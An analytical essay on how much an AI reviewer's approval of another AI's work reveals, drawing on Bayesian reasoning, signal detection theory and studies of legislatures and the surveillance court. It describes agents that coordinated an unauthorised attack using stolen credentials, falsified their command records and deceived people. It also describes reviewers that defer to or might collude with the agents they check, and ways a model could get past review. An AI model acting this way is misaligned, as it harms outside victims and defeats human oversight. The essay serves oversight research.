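# Telling real scrutiny from deference when AI systems oversee other AI systems

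## What an AI reviewer's approval can mean

In AI review of AI, one AI system (the reviewer) checks the work or conduct of another (the author). Researchers also call reviewers monitors, judges or auditors. A reviewer reads a code change, a proposed command or the record of a finished session, and returns a verdict, or a score that somebody later turns into a verdict. Companies adopted the practice because AI authors now produce far more than people can read. Most verdicts are approvals, and an approval alone gives little information about how the reviewer reached it.

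Code review is the most familiar case of AI approval. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated code review at OpenAI as a check on coding systems that can't be assumed to be trustworthy or correct. AI reviewers also grant permission for actions. A coding agent usually works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and has to ask before it acts outside. Until recently, the user answered these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a separate agent answers them instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a similar arrangement is now standard for most subscribers to Anthropic's own coding agent.

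Other reviewers read transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's actions and, often, its written reasoning. OpenAI uses one to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they end and refer suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Models also assign scores. To compare two permission systems, Anthropic had a model score coding sessions from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

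### The investigation of August 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They coordinated over an unauthorised message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. Their findings appeared on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a web version from Redwood Research (2026).

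The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. Three people could not read that much in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 in credits.

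The investigators left much of the judging to these analysis agents, according to the methodology appendix that Redwood Research published. GPT-5.6 Sol went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. For every stretch of text, it listed and explained the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, checked some of the underlying transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read those write-ups and checked selected passages by hand, but for three of the twelve sweeps they did not have time to read much of the output. The agents had produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators admitted that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

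They gave three reasons to worry about that.

The analysis agents made some plain errors. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had falsified the record of their own commands found at least 96 transcripts but missed several cases that the investigators came across anyway. An earlier sweep for deception had not picked up this behaviour at all. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of their agents' mistakes, but that no such researcher could have covered the material in the time available.

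The investigators also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the reviewed agent's own view of events without questioning it. They feared that its summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deceptions, but also that they made the agents' exploits sound more impressive and better coordinated than they were. A reviewer that adopts an agent's view of itself would make both errors.

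The investigators also considered whether the analysis agents might deliberately deceive them. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the incident. It produced 122 of the transcripts, in which it had worked with other agents on activity it knew to be out of bounds. The investigators thought that reading such transcripts might make the analysis agents more likely to think of colluding. The investigators noticed no lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed it.

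One episode illustrates the second worry. An agent in the incident used stolen credentials to submit a draft change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a bland, inaccurate description. The analysis agent that wrote this up never clearly stated that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first write-up might have overstated the problem, because the agent that submitted the change had obtained approval from the board and the repository's owner might have approved too. The "board" was the message board, so the approval came from the other agents taking part in the attack. Albergotti compared this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

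The episode shows that a capable reviewer can fail in this way, but METR did not say how often it happened. Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, quotes Greenblatt as saying that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were analysing, so the failure can't be attributed to a weak model reviewing a strong one's work.

### Five explanations of an approval

Suppose an overseer had received only the second analyst's verdict that the matter was less serious than it looked. The analyst could have reached that verdict in very different ways, and the same is true of any approval.

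The work may have been sound, since a charitable reading is sometimes correct. In another transcript, an agent had reasoned that a different piece of code would be "less suspicious", which sounds like a plan to fool a person. An analysis agent pointed out that the surrounding text was about an automated filter that rejected malicious-looking links. That reason came from the evidence, and a human can check it against the transcript. If most submitted work is sound, most approvals will be of this kind, which makes the other kinds hard to spot among them.

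The reviewer may have approved the work because it couldn't tell that something was wrong. The falsified command records that the sweep missed were mostly complicated and involved background processes that GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble following. Telling such a reviewer to be stricter would make it reject more work without making it better at identifying bad work.

The reviewer may have been lenient. Leniency is a reluctance to reject, regardless of how much the reviewer can detect. A lenient reviewer notices the stolen credentials and the misleading description but approves anyway, because it requires more than that to object.

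The reviewer may have deferred, meaning that it adopted the opinion of the author or some other party instead of making its own assessment. The second analyst's appeal to the board is an almost pure example. The submitted change was no less harmful because other agents liked it.

Alternatively, the reviewer may have colluded with the author, meaning that both broke the review rule in a way that served them, with or without an explicit agreement. The investigators had no specific evidence of collusion but could not rule it out. Other researchers have since looked for it in experiments.

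"Deferred" and "colluded" describe patterns in what a system does, and using them requires no claim about what, if anything, the system experiences. More than one explanation can apply, as when a reviewer defers on the parts of a submission it cannot follow and is lenient about the rest. An overseer still has to separate them, because a more capable model might help a reviewer that could not tell good work from bad but might do nothing about one that defers. Scrutiny, the opposite of all four failures, is review in which the verdict depends on the quality of the work, beyond what the author says about it. Testing for scrutiny requires a precise definition of "beyond what the author says about it."

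### A test for deference

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who cannot judge the evidence should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it should matter that many other experts side with one of them. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers agreeing with the guru should not persuade the layperson any more than the guru's word already did. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same source.

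Goldman proved the point with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. Put the author in the guru's place, the reviewer in the follower's, and let the hypothesis be that the work is sound. An overseer who hears the author vouch for the work, and then hears the reviewer approve it, should revise the odds like this:

odds that the work is sound = prior odds × P(author vouches | sound) / P(author vouches | faulty) × P(reviewer approves | author vouches, sound) / P(reviewer approves | author vouches, faulty)

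The first fraction measures how much evidence the author's word provides, and the second measures how much the reviewer adds. For a blind follower, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the reviewer adds nothing. Goldman noticed that this can happen even when the follower is far from blind. The follower might agree with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, but the fraction is still 1 as long as that percentage is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the guru.

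Applied to AI review, the condition is that, given what the author says, the reviewer is equally likely to approve sound and faulty work. A reviewer that approves everything or rejects at random also meets this condition without deferring to anyone. Deference therefore also requires the verdict to change with what the author says, so that confident authors get approvals and doubtful ones get rejections. An experimenter can test the first condition by keeping the author's statement and swapping sound work for faulty, and the second by keeping the work and changing the statement. A reviewer can also meet the conditions in part. The gap between its approval rates for sound and faulty work, with the author's statement held constant, then measures how much scrutiny is left.

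A reviewer can read the author's account and still pass this test. Goldman described two ways a second opinion can carry weight of its own. The second expert can reach a conclusion without relying on the first, as an independent eyewitness or a laboratory running its own experiment does. Or the second expert can listen to the first one's reasons, look for considerations that would defeat them, and agree only after finding that those considerations fail. A code reviewer that runs the tests itself is using the first method. If it instead reads the author's explanation and then searches for an input that would break the code, it is using the second, and its approval counts because the reviewer would have withheld it if it had found such an input.

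Giving weight to permission from someone entitled to give it isn't deference either. Trębacz and colleagues explained that the reviewer in Codex approves some nominally risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them. A user who owns the files may have them deleted, so the request changes the correct verdict. The second analyst in the Hugging Face case treated the message board as if it had that kind of authority. It also suggested that, as far as the agent knew, the owner might have consented. The owner was the right person to give permission, but an agent working with stolen credentials had little reason to think the owner had done so.

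The test cannot distinguish deference from collusion. A reviewer that recognises a fault but approves the work to protect the author will, like a deferential reviewer, approve both faulty and sound work once the author has vouched for it. Telling the two apart takes evidence of what the reviewer opened and wrote down before reaching its verdict.

Goldman also points out that two experts who never speak to each other may still have learned from the same teacher, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. He thought this common enough that nobody should assume experts are independent by default. An AI reviewer and an AI author built from the same model have, in effect, learned everything from the same sources, so the reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems.

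### Ability to discriminate and readiness to reject

A reviewer may let faulty work through because it can't detect the faults or because it is lenient. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar and for studying how people hear faint tones, separates the two. It uses three rates: the share of submissions that are faulty (the base rate), the share of faulty submissions that the reviewer rejects (the catch rate), and the share of sound submissions that it rejects (the false alarm rate). Together they determine the approval rate, the share of all submissions that get through, which is usually the only one of the four that anyone can read off a log.

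The theory divides a review into two steps. First, the reviewer examines a submission and becomes more or less suspicious of it, and this level of suspicion can be treated as a number. Faulty work tends to score higher than sound work, but the two ranges overlap because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks clean. The reviewer then rejects any submission that scores above a cut-off.

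A reviewer's ability is the distance between the two ranges, and its readiness to reject is the position of the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and raising it does the reverse. Only better evidence or better judgement can move the ranges further apart. The cut-off is visible in Anthropic's grading exercise, where the company counted harmful sessions at a cut-off of 7 and then at other levels while the model's severity scores stayed fixed. With most reviewers the cut-off is hidden, because they output only a yes or no.

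If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of work, a single formula gives the distance:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work. The bell curves are an idealisation, but separating the two quantities does not depend on them.

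A reviewer can be right to require strong evidence before rejecting work. If 5% of submissions are faulty, sound ones outnumber them 19 to 1. If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject only when the evidence it sees is at least 19 times as likely to appear in faulty work as in sound work. If a missed fault is 19 times as harmful, the evidence need only be as likely to appear in faulty work as in sound work. An overseer therefore has to state how harmful a missed fault is, relative to a false alarm, before calling a reviewer too lenient. A reviewer can also approve nearly everything and still be good at its job. The reviewer in Codex approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of the over-eager actions its developers had constructed to test it.

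### Three reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an AI author makes 1,000 submissions, 50 of them faulty, and attaches a note to each. In 50 of the notes it expresses doubt about its work, and 20 of those submissions are faulty. In the other 950 notes it sounds confident, and 30 of those submissions are faulty. Reviewers A, B and C each review all 1,000 submissions, and each rejects 50 and approves the other 950, or 95%.

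Reviewer A examines the work and rejects 40 faulty submissions and 10 sound ones. Reviewer B rejects 50 submissions at random. Reviewer C rejects the 50 submissions that the author expressed doubt about.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Faulty work rejected (of 50) | Sound work rejected (of 950) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Faulty share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
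| B | 95% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 95% | 20 | 30 | 40% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

All three reviewers approve 95% of the work, but A leaves 10 faults in what it approves, C leaves 30, and B leaves 47 or 48, which is the same proportion as in unreviewed work. A dashboard that showed only approvals would rank the three equally.

The formula gives A a d′ of about 3.15. With that same ability, A can be lenient or strict depending on its cut-off. A lenient cut-off requires stronger evidence for rejection. If it is set so that A wrongly rejects one sound submission in a thousand, A catches about 26 of the 50 faults and its approval rate rises to 97.3%. With a stricter cut-off, at which A wrongly rejects 5% of sound work, it catches about 47 faults and its approval rate falls to 90.6%.

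Reviewer C is the difficult case because its d′ of about 1.60 looks like real ability. It catches eight times as many faults as it would by chance. Anyone who tested C on submissions with known faults would conclude that it does useful work and might benefit from a better underlying model.

But C has no ability of its own. It rejects all 50 doubtful submissions, of which 20 are faulty and 30 sound, and approves all 950 confident ones, of which 30 are faulty and 920 sound. Within each group the verdict is the same whatever the quality of the work, and between the groups it follows the author's note exactly, so C meets both conditions for deference. The author had already pointed to every fault C caught, and an overseer who had read the notes would have lost nothing by dismissing C.

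Before any note or approval, the odds that a submission is sound are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. A confident note raises them to 920 to 30, or about 31 to 1. By Bayes' rule, C's approval then multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

To do the same for A requires one more assumption, that A catches 80% of the faults in both groups and that 9 of its 10 false alarms fall among the confident submissions. A then approves 911 of the 920 sound submissions with confident notes and 6 of the 30 faulty ones. Its approval makes soundness about five times likelier than the note alone did, and the odds climb to 911 to 6, roughly 152 to 1. (B multiplies by 1, like C. Since its verdicts ignore the notes, however, the right name for its failure is inability.)

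C's results also depend on the author's candour. If the same author stopped voicing doubt, because its training had rewarded sounding sure or because it had something to hide, C would approve all 1,000 submissions and its catch rate would drop from 40% to zero, while A's would not change. An overseer who had measured C's catch rate only on candid authors would have no warning of this drop. So even a correctly measured accuracy score cannot rule out deference unless someone also compares the reviewer's verdicts on sound and faulty work that came with the same statement from the author.

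### When deferring is rational

A reviewer that defers to the author, as patients do to surgeons, may be acting sensibly. If the author knows the code better, has run the tests, and has a long record of describing its own work accurately, a reviewer with poorer judgement will return more correct verdicts by adopting the author's opinion than by forming its own. Requiring that reviewer to judge independently would lead to more mistakes.

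Goldman's argument is consistent with that. He pointed out that the guru's followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they believe the same things, so a follower of an excellent guru is nearly always right. His conclusion was about listeners who have already heard the guru, for whom a follower's agreement only repeats the guru's opinion.

An overseer who installs a reviewer has in effect already heard from the author, who submitted the work as ready. The overseer wants the review to catch what the author got wrong or left out, and a reviewer that defers to the author will miss exactly that, even if deferring is rational. This remains a problem when the author is reliable, because a good record on ordinary submissions may not hold for the cases that matter most. Trębacz and colleagues gave a similar reason for having a separate agent decide permissions. They argued that the agent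 doing the work is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

A reviewer that scores better on its own verdicts can be less useful to the overseer. Suppose a reviewer D in the same example ignores the author's notes and has mediocre judgement. It also rejects 50 submissions, but only 15 of them are faulty, compared with 20 for C, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would keep C. If the overseer holds back every submission with a doubtful note as well as everything the reviewer rejects, the total with C is still 20 faults. With D it is 29, if D's 30% catch rate is the same for submissions with and without doubtful notes, because D finds about 9 of the 30 faults on which the author was confident. Using D also holds up about 34 more sound submissions, and whether catching 9 more faults justifies that depends again on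 how much harm a fault does.

An overseer may reasonably let a reviewer take a trusted author's word on some matters so that the reviewer can focus on others. The approval then means that the reviewer checked only the parts it examined. On everything else it repeats the author's view, so the overseer should count the two as one opinion.

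## Reading the approval rate

The approval rate is usually the first figure anyone has about a reviewer. Political scientists have long started with a similar figure, the number of government bills that pass, when judging whether a parliament examines bills or merely approves them. They have learned to interpret it cautiously.

### Passage rates in democracies and dictatorships

The usual measure is the box score, the percentage of a chief executive's bills that the legislature approves over some period. *Ruling by Statute* (Saiegh, 2011) collects box scores for 52 countries between 1946 and 2008, counting a bill as approved once the lower house had passed it. On average, about three quarters of executive bills passed, but the rate varied greatly between countries and over time within the same country. Saiegh's handbook chapter *LawMaking* (2014) gives roughly 80% for parliamentary democracies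 and 65% for presidential ones.

Dictators' bills don't always pass. Noble (2015), in *Rethinking ‘Rubber Stamps’*, a thesis on the Russian parliament, plotted Saiegh's figures for 14 authoritarian regimes over 92 country-years, and the success rates range from about 70% to 100%. Some dictatorships therefore passed a smaller share of executive bills than a typical parliamentary democracy does. An 80% approval rate alone is not enough to identify which kind of regime a legislature belongs to.

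The data on dictatorships are weak. Saiegh warned that rulers who always win may not bother to report their results, so the sample probably leaves out the most obedient assemblies. Noble found that the 84% figure for Russia in the late 1990s covered only the president's bills, not those from the rest of the executive. Better data might widen the gap between dictatorships and democracies.

Saiegh was puzzled that governments ever lose votes. A government that knows a bill lacks support can choose not to introduce it, and one that always did this would win every vote in any parliament. He argued that governments lose because they sometimes misjudge their support. In March 2003, Turkey's ruling party, which held a large majority, asked parliament to let 62,000 American troops into Turkey. Only about fifty of the party's members had objected in a straw ballot hours earlier. The vote was 264 to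 251 in favour with 19 abstentions, but the measure failed because the constitution required a majority of those present.

On this account, rejections depend heavily on how well the proposer can predict what the legislature will accept. Even a very strict legislature may reject almost nothing if its wishes are obvious.

### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this effect "anticipated reactions" in the 1930s. People who need a decision from someone powerful work out what that person would refuse, and don't ask for it. The powerful person has shaped the outcome without ordering or refusing anything, so a researcher who counts orders and refusals will find no influence.

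An AI author that had learned its reviewer's standard could drop its worst ideas before submitting, and the reviewer would then approve everything that arrived. In that case, a 100% approval rate would be a sign of effective review. But an author can also learn what the reviewer overlooks and submit faulty work in the form most likely to be approved. The approval rate rises in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from it whether the author has learned to do better work or to get past the reviewer.

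Barry Weingast and Mark Moran studied this ambiguity in 1983, using the case of the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency responsible for consumer protection and competition. The agency had regulated aggressively through much of the 1970s while Congress did little that looked like supervision, and at the end of the decade Congress abruptly turned against it. Weingast and Moran pointed out that the quiet years fitted two opposite explanations equally well. Congress might have neglected an agency that then ran out of control, which was the common view. Or the members who oversaw the agency might have wanted aggressive regulation, and the agency might have known that and supplied it, so nobody needed to hold a hearing. On the second explanation, Congress turned against the agency because the membership of the oversight committees had changed.

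Full control and complete abdication are observationally equivalent because both predict silence. To tell them apart, Weingast and Moran checked whether the agency's choice of cases shifted whenever the political leanings of its overseers in Congress did, as it should have if Congress was in control. They found that it had. Terry Moe later disputed their reading of the agency's history, but their method doesn't depend on that history. An overseer can use the method on an AI reviewer by changing something that ought to matter and checking whether the approvals change.

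Rejections can be ambiguous too. Noble objected that earlier work had treated every failed bill as a defeat inflicted by legislators, when an executive may let its own bill fail because ministers disagree or because another bill has already achieved the same purpose. In 2010 Vietnam's National Assembly voted down a $56 billion high-speed railway. One deputy called the vote a sign of growing independence, but the transport minister, who had reportedly staked his prestige on the project, said he was "not sad" to see it fail. An AI reviewer's rejections can be ambiguous in the same way, since rejecting a few duplicate or abandoned submissions would make an inattentive reviewer look alert.

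### A court that almost never refuses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may conduct surveillance for intelligence purposes. It resembles an AI reviewer more than a parliament does, because it applies a legal standard to individual requests. In nearly all cases it hears only from the government, as most AI reviewers hear only from the author.

Between 1979 and 2012 the court received 33,900 requests and denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics took this figure as proof that the court was a rubber stamp. According to a post on Lawfare, a site about national security law, people with first-hand experience of the process draw the opposite conclusion from it.

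Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argued that the court's approval rate is not evidence of neglect. Requests take up lawyers' time and put their reputations at risk, so the government has no reason to file ones it expects to lose. It is also unusually good at predicting the outcome because it has filed tens of thousands of requests with the same court.

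The court's procedure makes prediction even easier. Staff attorneys first write an analysis of a request, and the duty judge forms a preliminary view. A staff attorney passes that view to the government, which can add information, fix a doubtful request or drop it before submitting a final application. Clarke reasoned that without this step, the government would sometimes submit a request with, say, an 80% or 90% chance of approval, and its losses would lower the approval rate.

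The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate in an October 2013 letter that 24.4% of matters over three months had undergone substantive changes as a result of the court's questions or actions. For all of 2013, Lawfare reports 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2%. The two counts don't cover exactly the same matters, but the most likely reason for the gap is that most changes took place before the final application. Walton's figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the court signs whatever it receives. However, the figure comes from the court itself, and Clarke noted that little else was known about how the alterations worked.

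To test his explanation, Clarke looked at other proceedings in which a judge hears only one side. Courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the person searched. Approval rates were lower when the applicants were not government lawyers, at 90% for domestic abuse restraining orders in Connecticut and 92% for requests to re-examine a patent. That fits his explanation, since someone who seeks a single restraining order can't learn a judge's habits, though these proceedings also differ from warrant applications in other ways.

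James Carr, a former judge of the court, had offered a different explanation: the law sets a low standard, and most requests meet it. Clarke replied that, if so, approval rates should be lower for ordinary wiretaps with delayed notice, where the standard is higher, but they aren't. But if applicants adjust to whatever standard they face, approval rates will be close to 100% whether the standard is low or high, so equal rates can't show that the surveillance court's standard is high enough.

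Clarke explains how a careful court could approve nearly everything. That doesn't show this court was careful, because a court that would have approved anything would have produced the same 99.97% approval rate. Clarke advised looking at the substance of what the court approves instead of quoting the rate.

### Reviewers short of time

Approval rates are more informative when compared across many reviewers working under different conditions. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, made this comparison for American state legislatures, nearly all of which have two chambers. A bill that passes one chamber goes to the other for review. Using the histories of 186,453 bills from 2009 to 2018, they found that second chambers in the 44 states they analysed passed an average of 73.4% of the bills that reached them.

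As expected, there was less agreement where legislators had the means to examine the other chamber's work. On an index combining session length, pay and spending on staff, a legislature one standard deviation above the average had an agreement rate 11 to 12 percentage points lower than one that was a standard deviation below. When the three components were entered separately, only session length had a clear effect, so the evidence is strong for time and much weaker for staff. Political distance between the chambers mattered surprisingly little.

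Utah's legislators have little time to scrutinize bills. They pass about 460 a year in 33 working days and have no personal staff. Brown and Garlick estimated that, excluding voting time, a typical successful bill gets 4.2 minutes of floor time in its first chamber and 2.2 minutes in the second. They concluded that each chamber largely relies on the other to check the bills that start there. They thought this was due to a lack of resources, since they found no sign that it depended on the chambers being politically close.

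A lower agreement rate still doesn't prove better judgement. Brown and Garlick didn't measure whether the rejected bills were bad, and a second chamber may have other reasons to reject a bill. In 2018 the Massachusetts Senate held up a horse racing bill to retaliate against the Speaker of the House, and racing in the state briefly became illegal as a result.

Giving an AI reviewer a larger budget for reading and reasoning is like giving a legislature a longer session. Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer in Codex on GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting, and reported that more powerful models did better in their tests at recognising both risks and what the user intended. An overseer can give the same recorded requests to the same reviewer with a small budget and then a large one, which nobody can do with a legislature. If the reviewer then finds sound reasons to reject requests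 it had approved, the small budget was too small. If nothing changes, the small budget may have been enough, or the reviewer may not be using the budget it gets.

### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrated their permission system, Auto-review, with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

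The reviewer approved 99% of the actions it reviewed in the snapshot. OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, which shows how rarely the system interrupts anyone's work. This second figure would be misleading as a description of the reviewer, because it includes thousands of actions that no reviewer examined.

Whether 7 denials out of 720 requests is a good result depends on how many requests deserved denial. If only those 7 did, the reviewer made no mistakes. If 72 did, it caught fewer than 10% of them, even if all 7 denials were correct.

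| Requests that deserved denial (of 720) | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0 |
| 14 | 50% | 7 |
| 36 | 19% | 29 |
| 72 | 9.7% | 65 |

These catch rates are best cases. They would be lower if some of the 7 denials were false alarms, and zero in every row if all 7 were.

The general relation is:

approval rate = 1 − [catch rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

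The log records only the approval rate, which is the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side has three unknowns, so three very different reviewers could each approve 95% in the earlier example.

Trębacz and colleagues used the approval rate to measure usability, not safety. Suppose the reviewer caught about 90% of the bad requests among the 720, as it did with the constructed over-eager actions, and raised no false alarms. Its seven denials would then imply that about eight requests deserved denial and that it missed at most one. This reassuring estimate assumes that real dangerous requests are as easy to recognise as constructed ones. That assumption is hard to check because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous requests to test on, which is also why OpenAI constructed the cases.

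Clarke's explanation may also apply to Codex. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer gives a reason with its verdict, and the main agent is instructed to respond to a denial by finding a materially safer path or stopping to ask. Repeated denials end the run. Refused requests therefore set the agent back, and it learns something about the reviewer's standard from each one. But unlike the government's lawyers, an agent starting a new session doesn't remember earlier rulings, though its training may have taught it what to expect.

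Trębacz and colleagues also warned that a model hiding its intentions could anticipate the review and write a request that looked harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would never see it. Users can remove requests from review too. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff who used Codex had set a rule allowing every command that began with "python". The count of denials doesn't include actions that get past the reviewer in any of these ways.

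### Judging the approvals again

The direct way to check the 713 approvals is to draw a random sample and have a stronger reviewer, or a person, judge each request again. The sample has to be random because choosing the most suspicious-looking approvals would overestimate the fault rate and miss faulty approvals that look clean. The second judge should not know the first one's decision.

Suppose the overseer samples 100 of the 713 approvals and the second judge finds that 9 should have been denials. At that rate, about 64 bad actions got through in total. If the 7 denials were all correct, about 71 requests deserved denial and the reviewer caught roughly 10% of them. If the second judge had found no errors, the reviewer would look much better, although 100 cases are too few to rule out a small number of misses. The overseer should also check the 7 denials to count false alarms, which takes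 little work.

Intelligence surveillance mostly lacks a check that applies to ordinary wiretaps. When the police use an ordinary wiretap, the evidence usually comes up at a trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. Clarke noted that evidence from intelligence surveillance isn't tested this way, so the surveillance court's mistakes are less likely to come to light.

The second judge also makes mistakes, and when faults are rare, its false objections can outnumber the real misses it finds. If it wrongly objects to 5% of sound actions, it will raise about five objections in a sample of 100 even when the first reviewer missed nothing. A person therefore has to check each objection before it is counted as a miss. A stronger model built from the same base as the first may share its blind spots. People can be unreliable reviewers too. Trębacz and colleagues observed that users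 approve commands without fully understanding them, sometimes because they lack expertise and sometimes because they are tired.

The other remedy follows Weingast and Moran. An overseer can check whether the approval rate moves when the quality of the submissions moves. If the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same while the share of faulty work changes, then:

fall in approval rate = (catch rate − false alarm rate) × rise in base rate

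If a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of sound work, its approval rate should drop from about 95% to about 91% when the faulty share of the work rises from 5% to 10%. A reviewer that rejects at random will keep approving the same share. The overseer can also work backward from the approval rate. If it falls by 4 points after the faulty share rises by 5 points, the reviewer's catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate by about 80 percentage points.

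The quality of the author's work changes by itself when a company replaces the author with a newer model or gives it harder tasks. To use such a change, the overseer needs evidence of it from a source other than the reviewer, such as the share of code changes that later fail in use, and the new faults must be about as easy to spot as the old ones. If the author also expresses more doubt when it struggles, a drop in approvals is weaker evidence of scrutiny, because a reviewer that merely follows the author's confidence will also reject more. An approval rate that stays flat while quality clearly falls is a stronger sign that something is wrong.

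An overseer can run last month's 720 logged requests past a reviewer with stricter instructions and see which verdicts change, before their authors have had a chance to adjust. This removes a difficulty that Clarke thought unavoidable. He argued that even a thoroughly reformed surveillance court might go on approving everything, because the government would adapt its requests to the new rules.

### Where the comparison with legislatures stops

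A legislature may reject a bill that has nothing wrong with it because its members answer to different voters from the chief executive's, or want different things, and they are entitled to vote accordingly. *Legislating with the autocrat?* (Bonvecchi and Simison, 2026) argues from Argentina, Brazil and Spain that even in dictatorships, a legislature has more influence when the factions within the regime are strong enough to resist one another. A high passage rate can also mean that the government and the legislature agree.

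An AI reviewer is supposed to apply a standard that someone else has set, not represent a constituency. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that Auto-review may approve low-risk actions, and high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. A state senate can hold up a bill to gain leverage over the other chamber, but a reviewer that denied a harmless command for a similar reason would be malfunctioning. Political scientists may take a lower approval rate as a sign that a legislature is independent, but a lower rate is better in an AI reviewer only if the additional rejections are correct under the standard.

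AI reviewers are easier to check than parliaments. Nobody can say in general what share of a government's bills a parliament ought to reject, so there is no correct rate to compare with a passage rate of 75%. A request to run a command usually has a correct verdict under the reviewer's instructions, and a second judge can work it out. If the reviewer has faithfully applied a lax standard, a more attentive reviewer would not help, and the person who wrote the standard has to fix it.

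When the standard for a request is unclear, a second judge who disagrees with the first may just hold a different opinion. Trębacz and colleagues encountered this with requests prompted by malicious instructions hidden in material the agent had read. Their reviewer denied 99.3% of those that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data to outsiders. The rate fell to 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering, mainly because the reviewer judged some of the cases not serious enough to deny, and the researchers often agreed. An overseer who has approvals judged again should decide beforehand how to treat such cases. Otherwise the count of missed faults will include disagreements about what the rule means.

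## Counting the changes a reviewer causes

An approval count gives the same weight to a submission approved unchanged and one the reviewer sent back three times. The amendment rate, the share of submissions that change between proposal and approval, separates them. The surveillance court looked more active once its presiding judge counted the applications that had changed during review. But submissions also change for reasons unrelated to the reviewer, a problem that political scientists who study parliaments have also faced.

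### Viscosity

In *Legislative Behaviour* (1970), the political scientist Jean Blondel and his colleagues tried to measure how much legislatures affect a country's rules. Earlier researchers had mostly studied legislators' attitudes or inferred their ideology from their votes. Blondel's team instead studied bills, covering nearly every Irish bill in a session, half of the British ones, a third of the French and Indian ones, and a tenth of the Swedish ones.

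They called the property they were studying viscosity. A viscous liquid flows slowly. Similarly, a viscous legislature slows government bills down and changes them, while a compliant one passes them quickly and unchanged. Later writers have used the word more broadly. Radu (2011), in *Parliamentary Systems and the United States Congress*, defines it as a legislature's capacity to constrain the government.

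In 1969 Blondel guessed that the British parliament, like most others in Western Europe, accounted for no more than 4 or 5 per cent of rule-making. Arter and Wiberg quoted the guess in *Evaluating, Comparing and Classifying Legislatures* and complained that political scientists still had no clear indicators for testing it.

The changes an AI reviewer causes are more useful evidence of scrutiny than the time it takes, because someone can inspect the changes. An overseer can easily log review time, but it is weak evidence because a model can spend a long time on a submission and change nothing.

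### Who was behind the amendments at Westminster

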